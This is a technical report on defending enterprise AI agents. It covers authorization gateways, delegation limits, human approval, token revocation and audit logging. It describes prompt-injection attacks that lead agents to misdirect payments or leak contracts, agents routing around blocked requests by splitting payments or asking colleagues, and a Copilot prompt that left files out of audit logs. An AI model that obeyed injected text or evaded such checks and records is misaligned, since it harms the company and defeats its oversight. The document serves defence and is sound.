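The company could write its limits into the agent's standing instructions, but the model would then have to enforce them even when it reads text that an attacker wrote to override them. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested how well 15 models do this, using eight attack scenarios adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which researchers attacked live agents for two weeks. One model refused in all eight scenarios, two models refused in only three each, and the most expensive model refused in four. A model failed a scenario if it made the dangerous call in even one of five runs, so these are worst-case figures.

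aiAuthZ moves the decision to a gateway on a separate machine. The agent can neither read the gateway's policy nor change it. Before a tool call runs, the gateway makes four checks:

1. **Identity.** Each message from a user carries a code computed with that user's secret key, along with a timestamp and a number that works only once. The tool call must refer to the latest verified message, so the gateway knows whose authority applies.
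2. **Role.** The policy lists the roles that may use each tool. In the default configuration, the gateway refuses any tool that isn't listed.
3. **Arguments.** The gateway compares the details of the call with lists of permitted or forbidden file paths, web addresses and recipients, and limits how much the agent can write.
4. **Rate.** Each tool has a maximum number of calls per period.

The gateway also records each decision in a tamper-evident log.

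With the gateway in place, none of the dangerous calls in the eight scenarios reached a tool, whichever model made them. The policy gave the callers no right to use those tools, and Kodathala acknowledges that such a policy blocks the calls by definition. Still, the result shows that protection at the tool no longer depends on which model a company uses.

A second comparison shows more about the effect of the identity check. Kodathala tested aiAuthZ's full design and reduced versions of it against nine attacks from *Agents of Chaos* that were within its scope. The full version blocked all nine, while a version with argument rules but no user identity blocked four. In the other five, an impostor asked for something the owner was allowed to do, so the reduced version had to either allow it for both or block it for both. Kodathala built this version to resemble a competing system but didn't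 test the competitor's own software.

The test closest to the invoice agent used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. Kodathala added a rule that money could go only to known payees and ran 20 combinations of task and attack on each of two models. The gateway blocked all seven calls that the models made on the attacker's behalf. However, none of the attacks succeeded even without the gateway, so the test could show little benefit. The rule also reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 100% to 80% on both models, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. An accounts department often gets new suppliers, so it would need a separate procedure for adding them to the list.

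In the banking test, all the protection came from the payee list. The identity check passed because the injected text arrived while the agent was acting for a legitimate user. It would also pass if the supplier's email arrived while the agent was clearing the backlog for Ruiz. Identity checks stop people who claim to be someone else, but only the argument and rate rules help against injected instructions that the agent carries out with the current user's authority.

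aiAuthZ leaves two other gaps. It checks each call separately, so a series of permitted calls can still add up to something the company would forbid. It also protects only the tools that go through it. In tests with two agent runtimes, Kodathala left the runtimes' own tools for commands, files and web access switched on, and the model used those and never contacted the gateway. Kodathala supplies a program that looks for this mistake in configuration files. Stronger protection comes from a network on which the agent can reach only the gateway, or from keeping all credentials there so that a tool that goes around it can't log in to anything.

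### Narrowing permissions at every hand-off

When the invoice agent asks another agent for help, it has to pass on some authority. Scope attenuation is the rule that each hand-off may narrow the permissions but never widen them. If *Pᵢ* is the set of permissions that the *i*-th party in the chain holds, the condition is

*Pᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Pᵢ* for every hand-off.

One way to enforce it is to give each delegate the intersection of what it requests and what its delegator holds. Suppose Ruiz has four permissions: orders.read, orders.edit, suppliers.read and payments.submit. Three hand-offs might then go like this:

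| Hand-off | The delegate requests | The delegate receives |
|---|---|---|
| Ruiz to the invoice agent | orders.read, suppliers.read, payments.submit, payments.approve | orders.read, suppliers.read, payments.submit |
| The invoice agent to the supplier-check agent | orders.read, suppliers.read, suppliers.edit | orders.read, suppliers.read |
| The supplier-check agent to a records agent | suppliers.read, payments.submit | suppliers.read |

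The invoice agent can't approve payments because Ruiz can't. In the last row, the records agent requests payments.submit, which both Ruiz and the invoice agent hold. The request is denied because the supplier-check agent never had that permission to pass on. If the company checked each request only against Ruiz's permissions, the records agent could submit payments. With the rule in force, an attacker who takes over the records agent can only read supplier records.

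The condition still allows an agent to pass on all the authority it has. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that each delegation should strictly reduce the authority. That is safer, but it may be awkward when a delegate needs the same single permission as its delegator.

Something other than the agents has to apply the rule. OAuth's token exchange can record the chain of names, but Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that recording the chain doesn't narrow the access passed along it. In Muruaga's design, a gateway outside the model computes the intersection at each hand-off and signs the result. The gateway also passes down limits on quantities, such as the number of irreversible actions. If the invoice agent may take ten and has taken four, the next agent in the chain starts with at most six. Tallam discusses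 an alternative called a macaroon, a token to which restrictions can be added but not removed. The system that receives the token checks all the restrictions.

Ibrahim and Li, of Huawei, object that an ordinary token's contents stay fixed after the server issues it. They treat a delegation as a condition that the system rechecks at every request. For instance, an agent may read a mailbox only from inside the company's network. If the agent's process moves outside that network, the permission lapses without anyone revoking it. The receiving system has to check the delegation's current state each time, which is more work than verifying a signature.

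Attenuation alone doesn't limit totals. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two others, each of which may also buy one. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two. Agents could exceed a €5,000 payment limit in the same way. To prevent this, Zhou and Zhang describe reserving part of the shared limit before each purchase, with the check and the reservation done in one indivisible step so that two agents can't both claim the last item.

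### Reading documents and sending email

An agent that can only read sensitive documents, or only email outsiders, can't leak a contract. An agent with both permissions, which are two parts of the "lethal trifecta", can read a contract and then email it to a stranger. The document system approves the first request and the mail server approves the second, each correctly applying its own rules but without information about the other request.

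Tallam explains that common policy engines can't catch this because they are stateless, meaning they evaluate each request without a record of earlier ones. Enforcing a rule about combinations requires a component that handles every request and keeps a history of the session. Muruaga's gateway does this. The company sorts the agent's tools into types of action, such as "read confidential" and "send external", and lists the pairs that must not occur in the same session. The gateway records the read at 09:14 and refuses the send request at 09:16 because the two actions form a forbidden pair.

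An attacker could try to avoid the pair, for instance by copying the contract into a new file and sending the copy through an internal channel. Muruaga therefore also allows rules about longer sequences, such as reading, writing and then sending internally. The gateway refuses the step that would complete the sequence, even if the agent did other things in between.

Muruaga proves that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome, under three assumptions:

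- The list of rules is complete. Every forbidden outcome requires at least one pair of actions on the list.
- The gateway decides on requests one at a time. Otherwise, two agents could each perform half of a forbidden pair at the same moment.
- The list doesn't change during a session.

The first is the hardest to meet, and some of the results show what happens when it isn't met. Muruaga used three public benchmarks. On AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, to simulate a model that an attacker fully controls.

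| Test | Successful attacks without the gateway | With the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, data theft, with one rule missing | 100% | 39.9% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench, disruptive attacks | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench, stealthy attacks | 100% | 30% |
| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
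| AgentDojo, manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The zeros depend on good rules. Muruaga wrote a separate list for each benchmark, knowing which outcomes to prevent, and leaving out a single pair let about 40% of the data thefts through. The stealthy attacks that succeeded used two exporting tools that the benchmark's classifier had labelled "write" instead of "send external", so the rule that should have blocked them didn't apply. A company that connects a new tool would have to classify it correctly before the rules could cover it.

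The direct-harm attacks mostly succeeded because they needed only one permitted action, which no rule about combinations of actions can catch. The gateway therefore also checks whether each action fits the task the user declared at the start. This check accounts for most of the reduction in destruction and manipulation on AgentDojo. It fails when the attack looks like the task, and 12 of the 18 attacks that still succeeded on AgentDojo created a calendar event while the agent was doing a task that also involved writing.

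The controls also blocked legitimate work. Across 949 pairs of tasks and attacks, the agent completed 8.6 percentage points fewer tasks when a simulated person approved the actions that needed approval, and 13.9 points fewer when the gateway refused all of those actions. In Muruaga's own comparison with Progent, an earlier system that applies rules to individual calls, both systems stopped every attack in the domains available and completed a similar share of tasks. Careful rules for single calls therefore did as well on that benchmark as rules on combinations of calls.

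Both kinds of rule leave gaps for the invoice agent. The company can't forbid it from reading invoices and then submitting payments, or from reading mail and then answering it, because that is its job. Muruaga allows a declared task to switch off the rules against particular pairs before the session starts, but the task then loses the protection those rules gave. A payment to the wrong account becomes a single permitted action with a bad argument. Bounded Agents doesn't check that argument, while aiAuthZ would check it against a payee list but would miss a leak made up of permitted calls. Neither prevents an attacker from reading in one session and sending in the next, since Muruaga's gateway doesn't keep the history after a session ends.

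A more precise rule would track the data. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the invoice agent. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. An injected note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and ask to send it. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable.

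Their monitor records which files and data each new file came from, and treats a file as containing everything the agent used to make it. It can therefore block a report built from raw rows but allow one built from totals. A simple ban on sending after reading would block both. In a test with two small models, the monitor reduced unauthorized actions from 52 to 6 in 120 malicious runs for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer legitimate runs out of 120. The monitor needs a complete record of what the agent does. When some events were missing, it detected 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69, and the share of legitimate runs completed fell to 76.7%.

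### Asking a person

For cases that no rule settles, such as the first payment to a supplier, companies usually have a person approve the action. The main objection is that people who receive many requests start to approve them without reading, a problem called approval fatigue. NIST compares it to an attack in which thieves send someone login prompts until the person accepts one to make the prompts stop.

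The largest measurement comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also published the figures to support a product that replaces most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

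Users also approve harmful actions for reasons other than fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even an attentive person couldn't have judged the command. For example, a request to run a setup script doesn't show the code inside the script.

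The usual solution is to ask for approval less often and have each approval cover more. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step, and NIST mentions approved "flight plans" for the same purpose. Ruiz could approve a batch of twelve payment requests to named suppliers at their accounts on file, for no more than €38,000 in total, with the approval expiring at noon. Because the model might not stay within those limits, a gateway would enforce them and ask Ruiz again only about requests outside them.

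Some evidence suggests that people read plans more carefully than individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of permission requests. But people may reject a plan because they'd prefer a different solution, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one.

Setting permissions in advance can protect users less well than having them review each action, according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked about 60% of those seven. Another group, who first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action,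 such as spending money, blocked about 40%.

Participants in the rules group chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The group that reviewed every action individually approved 40% of the same actions. Yan added some participants to the rules group later without random assignment, and the rules covered broad categories, unlike Ruiz's list of twelve invoices. Still, a batch approval probably helps only if it settles what the agent may do, because the prompts will return if most of its limits are set to "ask".

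The content of the approval prompt also matters. Hossain and colleagues had 80 people each review 12 requests, half of them malicious. People shown a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the malicious requests. Those shown the exact details of the call approved 43.3%, and those shown the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. A fourth version stated the combined effect in one sentence, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. People shown this version approved 24.2%, but each version had only 20 participants, so the improvement over the full log could be chance.

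The better prompts also took longer to read, with a median of 33 seconds for the last version against 16 for the first. That delay is acceptable for one batch in the morning, but much less so for every tool call. Even with the best version, people approved about a quarter of the malicious requests, although half of all requests in the study were malicious, which gave reviewers reason to be suspicious. A company would be unwise to rely on approval alone to stop a supplier's email from triggering an improper payment.

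### Stopping a task and revoking its token

Suppose the agent receives a token for the finance system at 09:00 that is valid for 60 minutes. At 09:10 Ruiz notices that the agent has submitted a payment to the wrong account and presses the stop button. The agent runtime stops calling the model and its tools, but the token remains valid until 10:00, so anyone with a copy can use it for another 50 minutes. That could be a thief, or another program that received the token and is still working on its part of the task.

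The authorization server revokes the token in a separate operation. If the finance system checks the token with the authorization server at each request, it rejects the token from 09:10. If it checks only the signature and expiry time, it accepts the token until 10:00, because revocation doesn't change the token itself.

Revocation doesn't stop the agent either. The agent still has its mailbox and its other tokens, and if it holds a refresh token or can log in as itself, it can request a new token for the finance system. Since agents look for another route when a request fails, the invoice agent might even email a colleague and ask for the payment to go ahead. To end the incident at 09:10, the company needs several steps:

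| Step at 09:10 | What it ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the task | New steps by this agent | Use of any copy of the token, and work by other agents |
| Revoke the access token | Its use at systems that ask the authorization server | Its use until 10:00 at systems that don't ask |
| Revoke the refresh token and block the agent's own login | New tokens for this agent | Use of tokens it already has for other systems |
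| Cancel the request in the finance system | The payment, if it is still waiting | Nothing further from that request |

Zhou and Zhang note that revoking a credential doesn't cancel requests the agent has already submitted. If a finance system accepted a payment request while the credential was valid, it will normally process the payment even if the credential is later revoked. Similarly, if the agent has emailed a contract to a supplier, revoking its credential won't recall the email.

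If the connection failed at 09:09, the company may not know whether the payment reached the queue. Ordinary software handles this by repeating the request with the same identifier, so that the receiving system can detect a duplicate. An agent may instead try a new approach, such as splitting the €4,000 into two payments, and the finance system would then have no matching identifier with which to detect the duplication. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping the amount reserved and recording the outcome as unknown until the finance system confirms what happened.

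Delegation makes revocation harder to target. The supplier-check agent may be working for Ruiz and for another clerk at the same time, so blocking it completely would interrupt the other clerk's work. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that revokes a single link in the delegation graph. The shared agent keeps its access only as long as at least one valid chain of delegation still leads to it.

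## What an audit log of an agent's actions must record

When Ruiz presses the stop button at 09:10, the company knows about one wrong payment. It still has to find out what else the agent did that morning.

With a fixed workflow, an auditor could learn most of what happened from the definition, and the log would mainly confirm it. The invoice agent's configuration, however, only lists the tools it may use. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) separates the configuration before a run, which can show what an agent could do, from the record of the finished run, which can show what it did. In Zhao's example, a firm's configuration includes an approval step for emails, but that doesn't show whether anyone approved the emails the agent sent in March. Running the agent again doesn't help much, because it may take a different path.

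The log must also record failed steps. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether the agent did its job normally or kept rewording the message until it passed the check.

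### One log entry for one email

Suppose that at 09:06 the agent finds an invoice for €4,000 against an order worth €3,600. It emails the supplier about the difference and attaches a copy of the order. A useful log entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T09:06:41Z",
  "correlation_id": "backlog-1201-07",
  "initiating_user": "ruiz",
  "agent": "invoice-agent",
  "agent_version": "3.2.0",
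  "task": "Clear the invoice backlog of 1 December",
  "tool": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "billing@supplier.example",
    "body_sha256": "c83a...5d",
    "attachment_sha256": "07be...f2"
  },
  "grant": "g-2087",
  "approval": { "by": "ruiz", "time": "2026-12-01T09:02:10Z" },
  "result": { "status": "accepted", "message_id": "m-58113" }
}
```

The two "sha256" values are hashes, which let an auditor check whether a particular text or file is the one the agent sent, even though the log doesn't keep a copy. The grant is the permission Ruiz approved at 09:02, which covers emailing the suppliers in this batch about mismatches.

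If the agent had used Ruiz's own email account instead, the mail server's record would contain much less:

| Field | Question it helps to answer | What the mail server has if the agent uses Ruiz's account |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating user | For whom did the agent act? | Ruiz's name, but as the sender |
| Agent and version | Which software acted? | Nothing |
| Task | What was the agent supposed to be doing? | Nothing |
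| Tool | What kind of action was it? | An ordinary email |
| Arguments | Who received what? | The recipient and the attachment |
| Grant | Which permission covered it? | Only Ruiz's general right to send email |
| Approval | Did a person agree to it? | Nothing, since Ruiz appears to have written it |
| Result | Did it work? | Whether the server delivered the email |
| Correlation identifier | Which other records belong to it? | Usually nothing |

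The agent runtime may still have the missing details, but without a shared identifier the company has to match the two records by time and recipient. If Ruiz was also writing to suppliers that morning, the match may be uncertain.

The version field should cover the model, tools and skills as well as the agent's own code, because a change to any of them can change what the agent does. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) therefore records hashes of the agent's program, its tool connectors and any skills it has loaded.

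The arguments of a call are easy to leave out because the log entry still looks complete without them. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that shows an agent's call to a database but omits the query and the data returned. An auditor could see from this log that the call happened but couldn't reconstruct it.

They also prove that if a field needed to check a rule is missing from every relevant entry, the auditor can't decide whether the agent complied, however many entries there are. For example, a company may allow its agent to email only the addresses in the company's supplier records. Without the "to" field, an auditor with a year of logs can't tell whether the agent broke that rule.

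A correlation identifier matters more when agents call each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that each event include identifiers for the whole workflow, the current task and the task that called it. The company could use them to trace a database lookup by the supplier-check agent back to the invoice agent. The guide's sample event has no field for the user or the arguments, though, so it wouldn't show which clerk the lookup was for or which supplier it concerned.

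Separate fields also make a log much easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this on synthetic agent activity. When they looked up guardrail decisions by field, every result was relevant, but only 1.3% of plain text search results were. For delegations between agents, 7.7% of the text search results were relevant. The comparison favours their format because they designed its fields for such queries, but an investigator with thousands of tool calls to read would still notice the difference.

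### Two lists of minimum fields

AIMS (Kasselman et al.) and OpenAI's enterprise guide each list the minimum a company should record. AIMS words its list as requirements, although it is still a draft, while OpenAI's guide offers its list as advice.

| Information | AIMS draft | Enterprise guide |
|---|---|---|
| User behind the action | Yes, if there is one | Yes |
| Agent | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's version | No | No |
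| Task | No | Yes |
| Tool or system | Yes | Yes |
| Arguments | No | Destination only |
| Decision to allow or refuse | Yes | Yes |
| Human approval | No | Yes |
| Result of the action | No | Yes, including its material effect |
| Link to other records | Correlation identifier | Correlation with existing security records |
| Risk assessment behind the decision | Yes | No |
| Later revocations and their causes | Yes | No |

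The AIMS fields are best suited to finding out why a system allowed or refused a request. OpenAI also wants incident responders to distinguish a blocked attempt from an action that was carried out, which requires the log to record the result.

With only the AIMS fields, the 09:06 entry would show that the invoice agent asked to send an email for Ruiz and that the system allowed it. The entry would be the same if the agent had sent the order to a journalist. Zhao found this gap in the version the IETF working group published in September 2026, and notes that OWASP, a software security organization, does recommend recording arguments. OpenAI's "destination" probably includes the recipient of an email, but it wouldn't include the amount of a payment.

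Both lists are minimums, so a company that follows either one can also log the arguments. It would help to start from the rules the company wants to check and make sure the log contains every field needed to check them.

### What each system can observe

No single system can fill in the whole entry reliably. OpenAI recommends combining records from the gateway, which show what an agent attempted and with what authority, with records from the runtime, which can help explain the purpose. For the invoice agent's email, four systems hold part of the evidence:

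| System | What it can observe | What it can't observe |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime | The task, the documents the model received, the tool call and the reply | Whether the supplier received the email |
| Authorization server | The grant and Ruiz's approval | What the agent did with the grant |
| Gateway | Each request that passes through it, including those it refuses | The reason for a request, and any request that takes another route |
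| Mail server | The actual recipient, the attachment and the delivery | The task |

Zhao works through a constructed case in which these records come from different writers. A firm requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment, through a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. An auditor examines several emails, including these three:

- For the first, the agent's log cites a grant. The authorization server's log shows that the user approved it three seconds earlier, and the mail gateway's log shows delivery one second later, with the same recipient and hash. The email complied with the policy.
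- For the second, the agent's log contains only a click on a confirmation box in the chat window. The gateway delivered the email, but the authorization server's log is complete for the period and contains no matching grant. The email violated the policy, even if the user meant to send it.
- For the third, the agent's log has neither a grant nor a correlation identifier, and the firm has lost the authorization server's log for that hour. The auditor can't decide. Zhao considers it an error to report a violation here, because there may have been a grant in the missing log.

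In the second email, the agent's own software wrote the only evidence of approval. The "approval" field in our entry has the same weakness unless the company can check it against the authorization server's log. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that in real deployments the field should contain a cryptographic signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action.

### The model's explanation

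Many models write out some reasoning before a tool call, such as "The supplier needs to see the original order, so I will attach it." Researchers disagree about whether the log should include this text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends recording it, along with the plans an agent rejected and the influence of the information it retrieved. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the reasoning out of their recorder because its form varies between models and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and some model providers may prohibit customers from logging it.

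Even when a company can keep the model's reasoning, it is weaker evidence than the record of the action. An auditor can check the runtime's entry for the email against the mail server's own record, but nothing outside the model can confirm why it attached the order. A model manipulated by an instruction hidden in an invoice may leave that instruction out of its explanation.

The documents that the model received are a better clue to the cause of an action than the model's own explanation. Bindschaedler and colleagues record which sources an agent retrieved before each action, with a hash of each one. If the log shows that the agent read a supplier's email just before it submitted a payment to a new account, investigators can check whether the email contains an instruction to make that payment. The order of events alone doesn't prove that the email caused the payment. The model's explanation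 can also give investigators a lead, as long as they check it against other records.

### The files missing from Copilot's audit records

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that finds and summarizes a company's files and emails. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot's audit records identify the user, when and where the interaction took place, and the files or other resources Copilot accessed. But for some requests in 2024 and 2025, the records left out the files.

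Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, reports in the company's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that Copilot sometimes summarized a file without the audit log showing that it had opened the file. Korman noticed this on 4 July 2025, and further tests showed that a user could cause it by asking Copilot not to link to the file in its answer. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential documents this way without leaving the usual trace. Korman came across the problem while testing a product that relied on the log, so it could also happen to users who weren't trying to hide anything.

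Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found the problem earlier and described it in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to heise online's *AI assistant*. Korman learned of this only after reporting the problem again, and says that Bargury had disclosed it at the time.

Microsoft's handling of the second report went as follows:

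- **7 July 2025:** Microsoft marked the report as "reproducing", meaning that its staff were trying to confirm the problem.
- **10 July:** Korman tried to collect more evidence and found that Copilot's behaviour had already changed.
- **2 August:** Microsoft told Korman that it would release the full fix on 17 August and that Korman could publish from the next day.
- **14 August:** On a call, Microsoft said it had no plans to tell customers about the problem.
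- **17 August:** The fix was due, and the AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry* gives this as the date of the repair.

Microsoft's side is known mainly from the replies that Korman quotes. Korman had asked for a CVE number, which would have put the flaw in the public register. Microsoft first answered that it issues these numbers only when customers have to take action, and that it would update Copilot automatically. Korman pointed out that this contradicted Microsoft's own policy. Microsoft had introduced CVEs for its cloud services in *Toward greater transparency* (2024), and heise online reports that the policy explicitly covered critical flaws that customers don't have to fix themselves. Microsoft then said it had rated this flaw "important" rather than "critical". Korman accepts that this explanation is consistent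 with the policy but disagrees with the policy.

There is a case for notifying customers regardless of the CVE rules. Customers didn't need to install anything, but some may have relied on incomplete records in an investigation or to meet a legal duty. Korman argues that any organization that used Copilot before 18 August may have gaps in its log. That is plausible because the problem occurred so easily, but neither Korman nor heise online gives a figure for how many records were affected or suggests that the fix restored file names missing from older records.

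The fix seems to have worked for new audit records. On 22 August, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) described a test in which the writer asked Copilot to summarize a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference. The audit record contained the file's details. This was a single test, but it used almost the same request as Korman's.

In the terms of Nian and colleagues, these interactions were in the record but not recoverable from it, because the log entries lacked the file name. Microsoft hasn't explained the cause in its replies to Korman. The file name disappeared when the user asked for no link, so the software may have built its list of files from the links in the answer. A company that builds its own agent can avoid this mistake by having the component that opens a file write the log entry, regardless of what the model includes in its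 answer.

Microsoft got one part of the design right by keeping the agent's actions separate from the user's. When Copilot opens a file for an employee, the audit log records a Copilot interaction rather than an ordinary file access by that employee. Korman agrees with this choice.

Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports a later problem with records of changes to agents. From at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, failed to log certain administrative actions that affected how people share, publish and authenticate agents, and the agents' logging settings. Microsoft fixed this by 5 October, but two of the four kinds of event that Datadog had reported were again missing from some records in March 2026. Without these events, an auditor may have a full record of what an agent did and still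 not know who gave more people access to it.

### Privacy and secrets in the log

A detailed log can also harm the company that keeps it. Office 365 for IT Pros notes that the other side in a lawsuit could demand files that records show Copilot opened for an employee. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log may contain the whole task, personal data the agent retrieved and details of its tokens, which would make it a valuable target for attackers.

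Companies can reduce this risk by separating metadata from content. Metadata describes the action, including who sent an email, when, to whom and under which grant. Content is the text of the email and its attachments. Microsoft partly does this. Its audit records list each message by number and mark it as a prompt or a reply. Office 365 for IT Pros retrieved the text from separate compliance records in the user's mailbox.

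Bindschaedler and colleagues go further by encrypting the content of each event with its own key. If an auditor needs three events out of a thousand, the company can hand over three keys, and the other 997 stay unreadable. This works only while the company controls which keys it discloses. The event keys are derived from a shared key for each batch, so a court order for the shared key would expose the whole batch.

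Different readers also need different parts of the log. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes that users see the consequential steps, developers see detailed errors, and auditors see which policies, permissions and software versions applied. A person affected by an action would see only that action, its stated basis, who was responsible and how to seek a remedy. For example, a supplier could learn why the agent had questioned its invoice without seeing anyone else's prices.

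No part of the log should contain secrets. Kasselman and colleagues recommend recording a token's identifier or hash instead of the token. Arguments and error messages also need filtering, since debug output can include a working key.

A hash can't restore an attachment the company has deleted, though it can confirm that a copy from the supplier matches the original. It also gives little protection to something short and predictable, such as a bank account number, because an attacker could hash all the plausible numbers and look for a match. The invoice agent's log should keep the recipient, the amount and a reference to the supplier's record readable. The company could keep the full emails in a separate store with fewer readers and an earlier deletion date.

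### Article 12 and the logging standards

Some companies will soon have a legal duty to use systems that can keep logs. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao, the EU's amending regulation of 8 July 2026 sets two starting dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as selecting job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness.
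- **2 August 2028** for AI in the products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices.

The duty in Article 12 depends on the use or the product, so a company doesn't fall under it just by using an AI agent. A company's agent for ranking job applicants is probably high-risk, but its agent for matching supplier invoices with purchase orders probably isn't.

Zhao objects that Article 12 requires recording but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular question or who should write them. A system could therefore keep logs as the Act requires and still leave an auditor unable to show that a person approved a certain email.

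Technical standards may add some detail about what logs must record. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, was a final draft when Zhao checked it in September 2026. On 28 August it had reached stage 50.20, when national standards bodies vote on the final text. That vote normally takes about eight weeks, so the standard may be close to publication. A European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was also awaiting approval in late September. Zhao didn't have access to either text, so it isn't yet clear whether the standards will require logs to include an action's arguments, such as the recipient of an email.

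## Showing that a log is intact and complete

Suppose the log for the morning of the wrong payment lists twelve actions by the invoice agent. Before relying on it, an auditor needs to know whether anyone changed an entry afterwards and whether the agent did anything that wasn't logged. Cryptography is good at exposing changed entries, but finding an unlogged action requires a record from a different source.

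### A hash chain with three entries

The usual protection against changes is a hash chain. It relies on a hash function *H* for which, in practice, nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash. In the chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, rᵢ)*

Here *rᵢ* is the content of entry number *i*, and *h₀* is a fixed starting value. The aiAuthZ gateway builds its audit log this way, according to Kodathala. Three entries from the morning might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

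| *i* | Entry *rᵢ* | Calculation | Stored hash *hᵢ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02, Ruiz approves grant g-2087 | *H(h₀, 1, r₁)* | 5b1e |
| 2 | 09:08, the agent submits a request to pay €4,000 to account 7731 | *H(5b1e, 2, r₂)* | c07a |
| 3 | 09:10, Ruiz stops the task | *H(c07a, 3, r₃)* | 91d4 |

Suppose an administrator later changes account 7731 in the log to 2046, the supplier's account on file, to hide the mistake. When the auditor recalculates the hash of entry 2, the result is 2f66 instead of c07a, so the auditor can tell the entry was changed. If the administrator also replaces the stored hash with 2f66, entry 3 fails the same check, because its stored hash depends on c07a. Deleting entry 2 would leave a gap in the numbering and break the link to entry 3.

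A plain hash chain can't reveal a change to the last entry in a log, because no later entry includes that entry's hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, and a plain hash chain detected them at nine positions but missed those at the final event.

### Rebuilding the chain

An administrator who controls the whole log can avoid detection by recalculating every hash from entry 2 onward. The calculation needs no secret, and the new chain is consistent. Bindschaedler and colleagues also simulated ten attempts to rewrite a log from some point onward, and the chain alone detected none of them.

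A company can detect a rebuilt chain by keeping a checkpoint, a copy of the latest hash, with someone the administrator doesn't control. If the company sends 91d4 to its outside auditor at 09:15, the auditor can later compare it with the hash at entry 3. The rebuilt chain has a different hash there, because the administrator can't find a false entry that produces 91d4. aiAuthZ provides its latest hash on request so that a company can store it elsewhere, such as in storage that prevents overwriting.

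A checkpoint protects only the entries that came before it. With a checkpoint every fifteen minutes, an administrator has up to fifteen minutes to alter a new entry unnoticed. Even for earlier entries, tampering is detected only if someone compares the log with the checkpoint.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a scheme for a machine that keeps its own log and may later be taken over by an attacker. The scheme combines a hash chain with a secret key that changes after every entry. The machine and a trusted server share the starting key. After using a key to authenticate an entry, the machine replaces the key with its hash and deletes the original. An attacker who takes over at 09:30 finds only the current key and can't use it to recover the key for the 09:08 entry.

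Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, the conference version of the same work, describes two limits that still apply. Nothing can protect the entries a machine writes after an attacker takes it over, because the attacker then decides what it writes. Cryptography can reveal a deletion but can't prevent one. A machine that always has a fast and reliable connection to the trusted server can send each entry there as it writes it. Enterprise agents usually have such a connection, so this is often the easiest protection.

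### Proving that one entry among a million is present

Checking one entry in a hash chain against a later checkpoint means going through every entry in between. This is slow for a large log, and it may reveal a great deal about other emails to an auditor who is interested in only one.

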